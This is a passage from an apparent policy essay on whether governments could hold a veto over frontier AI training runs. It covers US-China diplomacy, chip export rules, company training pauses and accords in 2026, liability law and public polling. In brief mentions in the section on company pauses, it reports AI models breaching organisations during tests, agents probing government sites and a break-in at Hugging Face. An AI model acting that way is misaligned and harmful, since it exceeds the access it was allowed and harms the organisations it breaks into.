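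Trump also objected on grounds of sovereignty at the November summit, where he told other leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and would not allow anything to "control or stifle" AI. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) has the full statement, in which he called AI "almost completely good". In Aarne and Petrie's model, a leading country with an 80% chance of winning the race prefers an agreement only if it believes the risk of catastrophe is above about 17%. Given his view of AI, Trump probably puts the risk lower than that.

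Trump's position is less fixed than that speech suggests. CNA reports that he told Fox News he and Xi both wanted moderate safety regulations and would work on them together. The two governments could do this by setting similar rules at home, without giving each other any say in their decisions.

The United States already refuses to sell China some advanced AI chips. According to Bessent, the most advanced Nvidia chip that Chinese companies could buy under licence was the H200, which is not Nvidia's best. On 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met, the US Commerce Department also began to require licences for shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, so that Chinese companies couldn't rent them there. It exempted companies headquartered in the United States.

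Beijing could see a veto over training runs as a second American control, on top of the limits on chip sales. The United States could make the offer attractive by selling China better chips in exchange for joint review, much as Belfield suggests. But it has kept chips, probably the concession China wants most, out of the AI talks. Trump has suggested allowing sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, when better ones are available.

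China threatened countermeasures against the November rule. China's suspension of its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was also due to expire that month, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. If each government expects the other to use every supply it controls as leverage, it will expect the other to use a veto that way too.

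Inspection would be another obstacle, since reviewers would learn how to copy the runs they review. China has a further reason for secrecy, because an honest register of its chips would reveal any that companies had smuggled past American controls. Guo Shan, an economist, told CNA she thought a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China had reduced the chances of talks on AI safety. She said the Chinese could see the Americans fighting among themselves and didn't know which of them to talk to.

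Neither side can be sure how long a promise would last. Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November, and a treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate. William Yang of the International Crisis Group expects a more competitive relationship once the new Congress meets in January. But some Democrats want much stricter rules than Trump does. Representative Yassamin Ansari has called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. If Congress restrained American companies, it might accept a joint regime more readily because the companies would have less to lose, or it might decide that American law was enough.

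China's government is more enthusiastic about international institutions, but for different purposes. Semafor noted that China's top diplomat wanted to speed up the creation of a global AI cooperation organisation. Xi has promoted open-source AI and offered help to developing countries, and he told an audience in Shanghai in July that AI "should not be a solo performance by a single country". This approach appeals to countries that fear dependence. But open-source AI fits badly with a veto over inference, because nobody can withdraw permission to run a model once people everywhere have downloaded its weights.

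### What companies stopped in 2026

Companies have been more willing to stop than governments have. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Anthropic, whose models had breached three organisations during tests, announced its own pauses (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). OpenAI reportedly made a second, broader pause (Associated Press, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, 2026) and cancelled a model launch after internal safety tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026).

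| Company and month | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic, August | Outside cybersecurity tests and its riskier reinforcement learning | Several weeks for the training |
| OpenAI, September | Other training, tests and tool use with its most capable models | Until it was confident in new safeguards |
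| OpenAI, September | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No new date |

These pauses cost developers money and delayed them in a very competitive market, so they are evidence that leading developers will sometimes stop. In the September case, OpenAI committed to a condition instead of a date, which is closer to how a veto regime would work.

But in every case the company itself decided what to stop and when to resume. It acted after something had gone wrong, whereas a start switch is supposed to prevent the first accident. Most of the pauses were also narrow. OpenAI began to release its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September, six days after it ended the hold on its largest run. None of the pauses bound a rival, so each company risked letting the others gain too much in the meantime.

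Anthropic had already changed its policy because of that problem. *The end of voluntary pauses* (Transformer, 2026) reported that the company dropped a pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would not pause if it had no significant lead over its competitors. A company with this policy might well accept a veto that stopped everyone at once, but it will hold back less and less on its own as the race gets closer.

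In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside AI companies, the companies would coordinate on the pace of progress, and governments would then cooperate globally. Anthropic committed only to the first step, since the other two need partners. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with the general aim and promised to match that step. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, although the company had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns.

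Embedded evaluators could supply much of the information that veto holders would need, including warnings that never reach a company's leaders, but they could stop a run only if they were given that power. Companies would go further if they coordinated their pace. However, rivals who agree to slow down their products may break competition law, so they would probably need a government's help.

On 29 September, Trump signed an accord on AI safety with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*). The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The accord is voluntary, and a company that breaks it faces no legal penalty.

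An external auditor is useful for almost any later regime, since five governments could all ask to see the same report. But the accord doesn't require anyone's approval for a training run, and it involves only one government, which can revise its expectations at any time. Trump signed it less than two months before he told other leaders that he would not let anyone control the technology. That statement is consistent with the accord, which leaves control with American companies.

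### The view that existing law is enough

Some critics of the Finnish and Norwegian initiative want tougher action and think a new treaty would delay it. Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the German civil rights group AlgorithmWatch, argues that negotiating a worldwide agreement takes years, during which companies can carry on undisturbed. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he says the European Union and the US government could act now by enforcing European rules and anti-hacking laws and by making developers liable. He thinks the reckless behaviour would stop quickly if executives faced prison or their companies faced fines in the billions.

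Negotiating a multilateral veto would be slow. The United States needed two years to agree on Intelsat with its own allies, and a veto would require more of rivals. Unlike a treaty, national laws let a country act against its own companies without first persuading Beijing or Washington. Where the law already forbids the act, as with the break-in at Hugging Face, the threat of prosecution could change a company's behaviour long before governments agreed on a voting rule.

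This approach works less well when the harm is too large to punish afterwards. A fine in the billions might deter careless testing, but it can't compensate anyone for a catastrophe, and a court can't collect more than a company owns. National law also doesn't help a country whose neighbour chooses not to enforce its own. If the Chinese government backed a dangerous project, American prosecutors could do little about it, and vice versa.

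Governments don't have to choose between the two. As Triolo pointed out about the hotline, a country can't tell another what its own companies are doing until it requires them to report. Domestic reporting, inspections and licences would reduce risk even if no treaty followed, and would later give each veto holder something to show the others.

### What the public wants

Surveys in the United States have found broad support for slower AI development. In a 2023 YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, which favours stronger regulation, 72% of American voters preferred to slow it down and 8% to speed it up. Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project (2025) found in *Reward, Risk, and Regulation* that 80% of adults wanted the government to keep rules for safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred speed with fewer rules.

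Both surveys came before the accidents and pauses of 2026, which may have changed people's views in either direction. Neither survey mentioned any drawbacks of slowing down. Voters might answer differently if told that China would not slow down too, or that a refusal could delay a new medicine.

Americans who support slowing down AI may not support foreign vetoes. Respondents in both surveys answered questions about the pace of development or their own government's rules. Someone who wants the US government to regulate OpenAI strictly may be furious if China can block a run that the US has approved. They might accept this if the US could block Chinese runs in return, or if no country could block a run alone. To measure support for a veto, a pollster would have to describe a specific voting rule and name the countries with votes.
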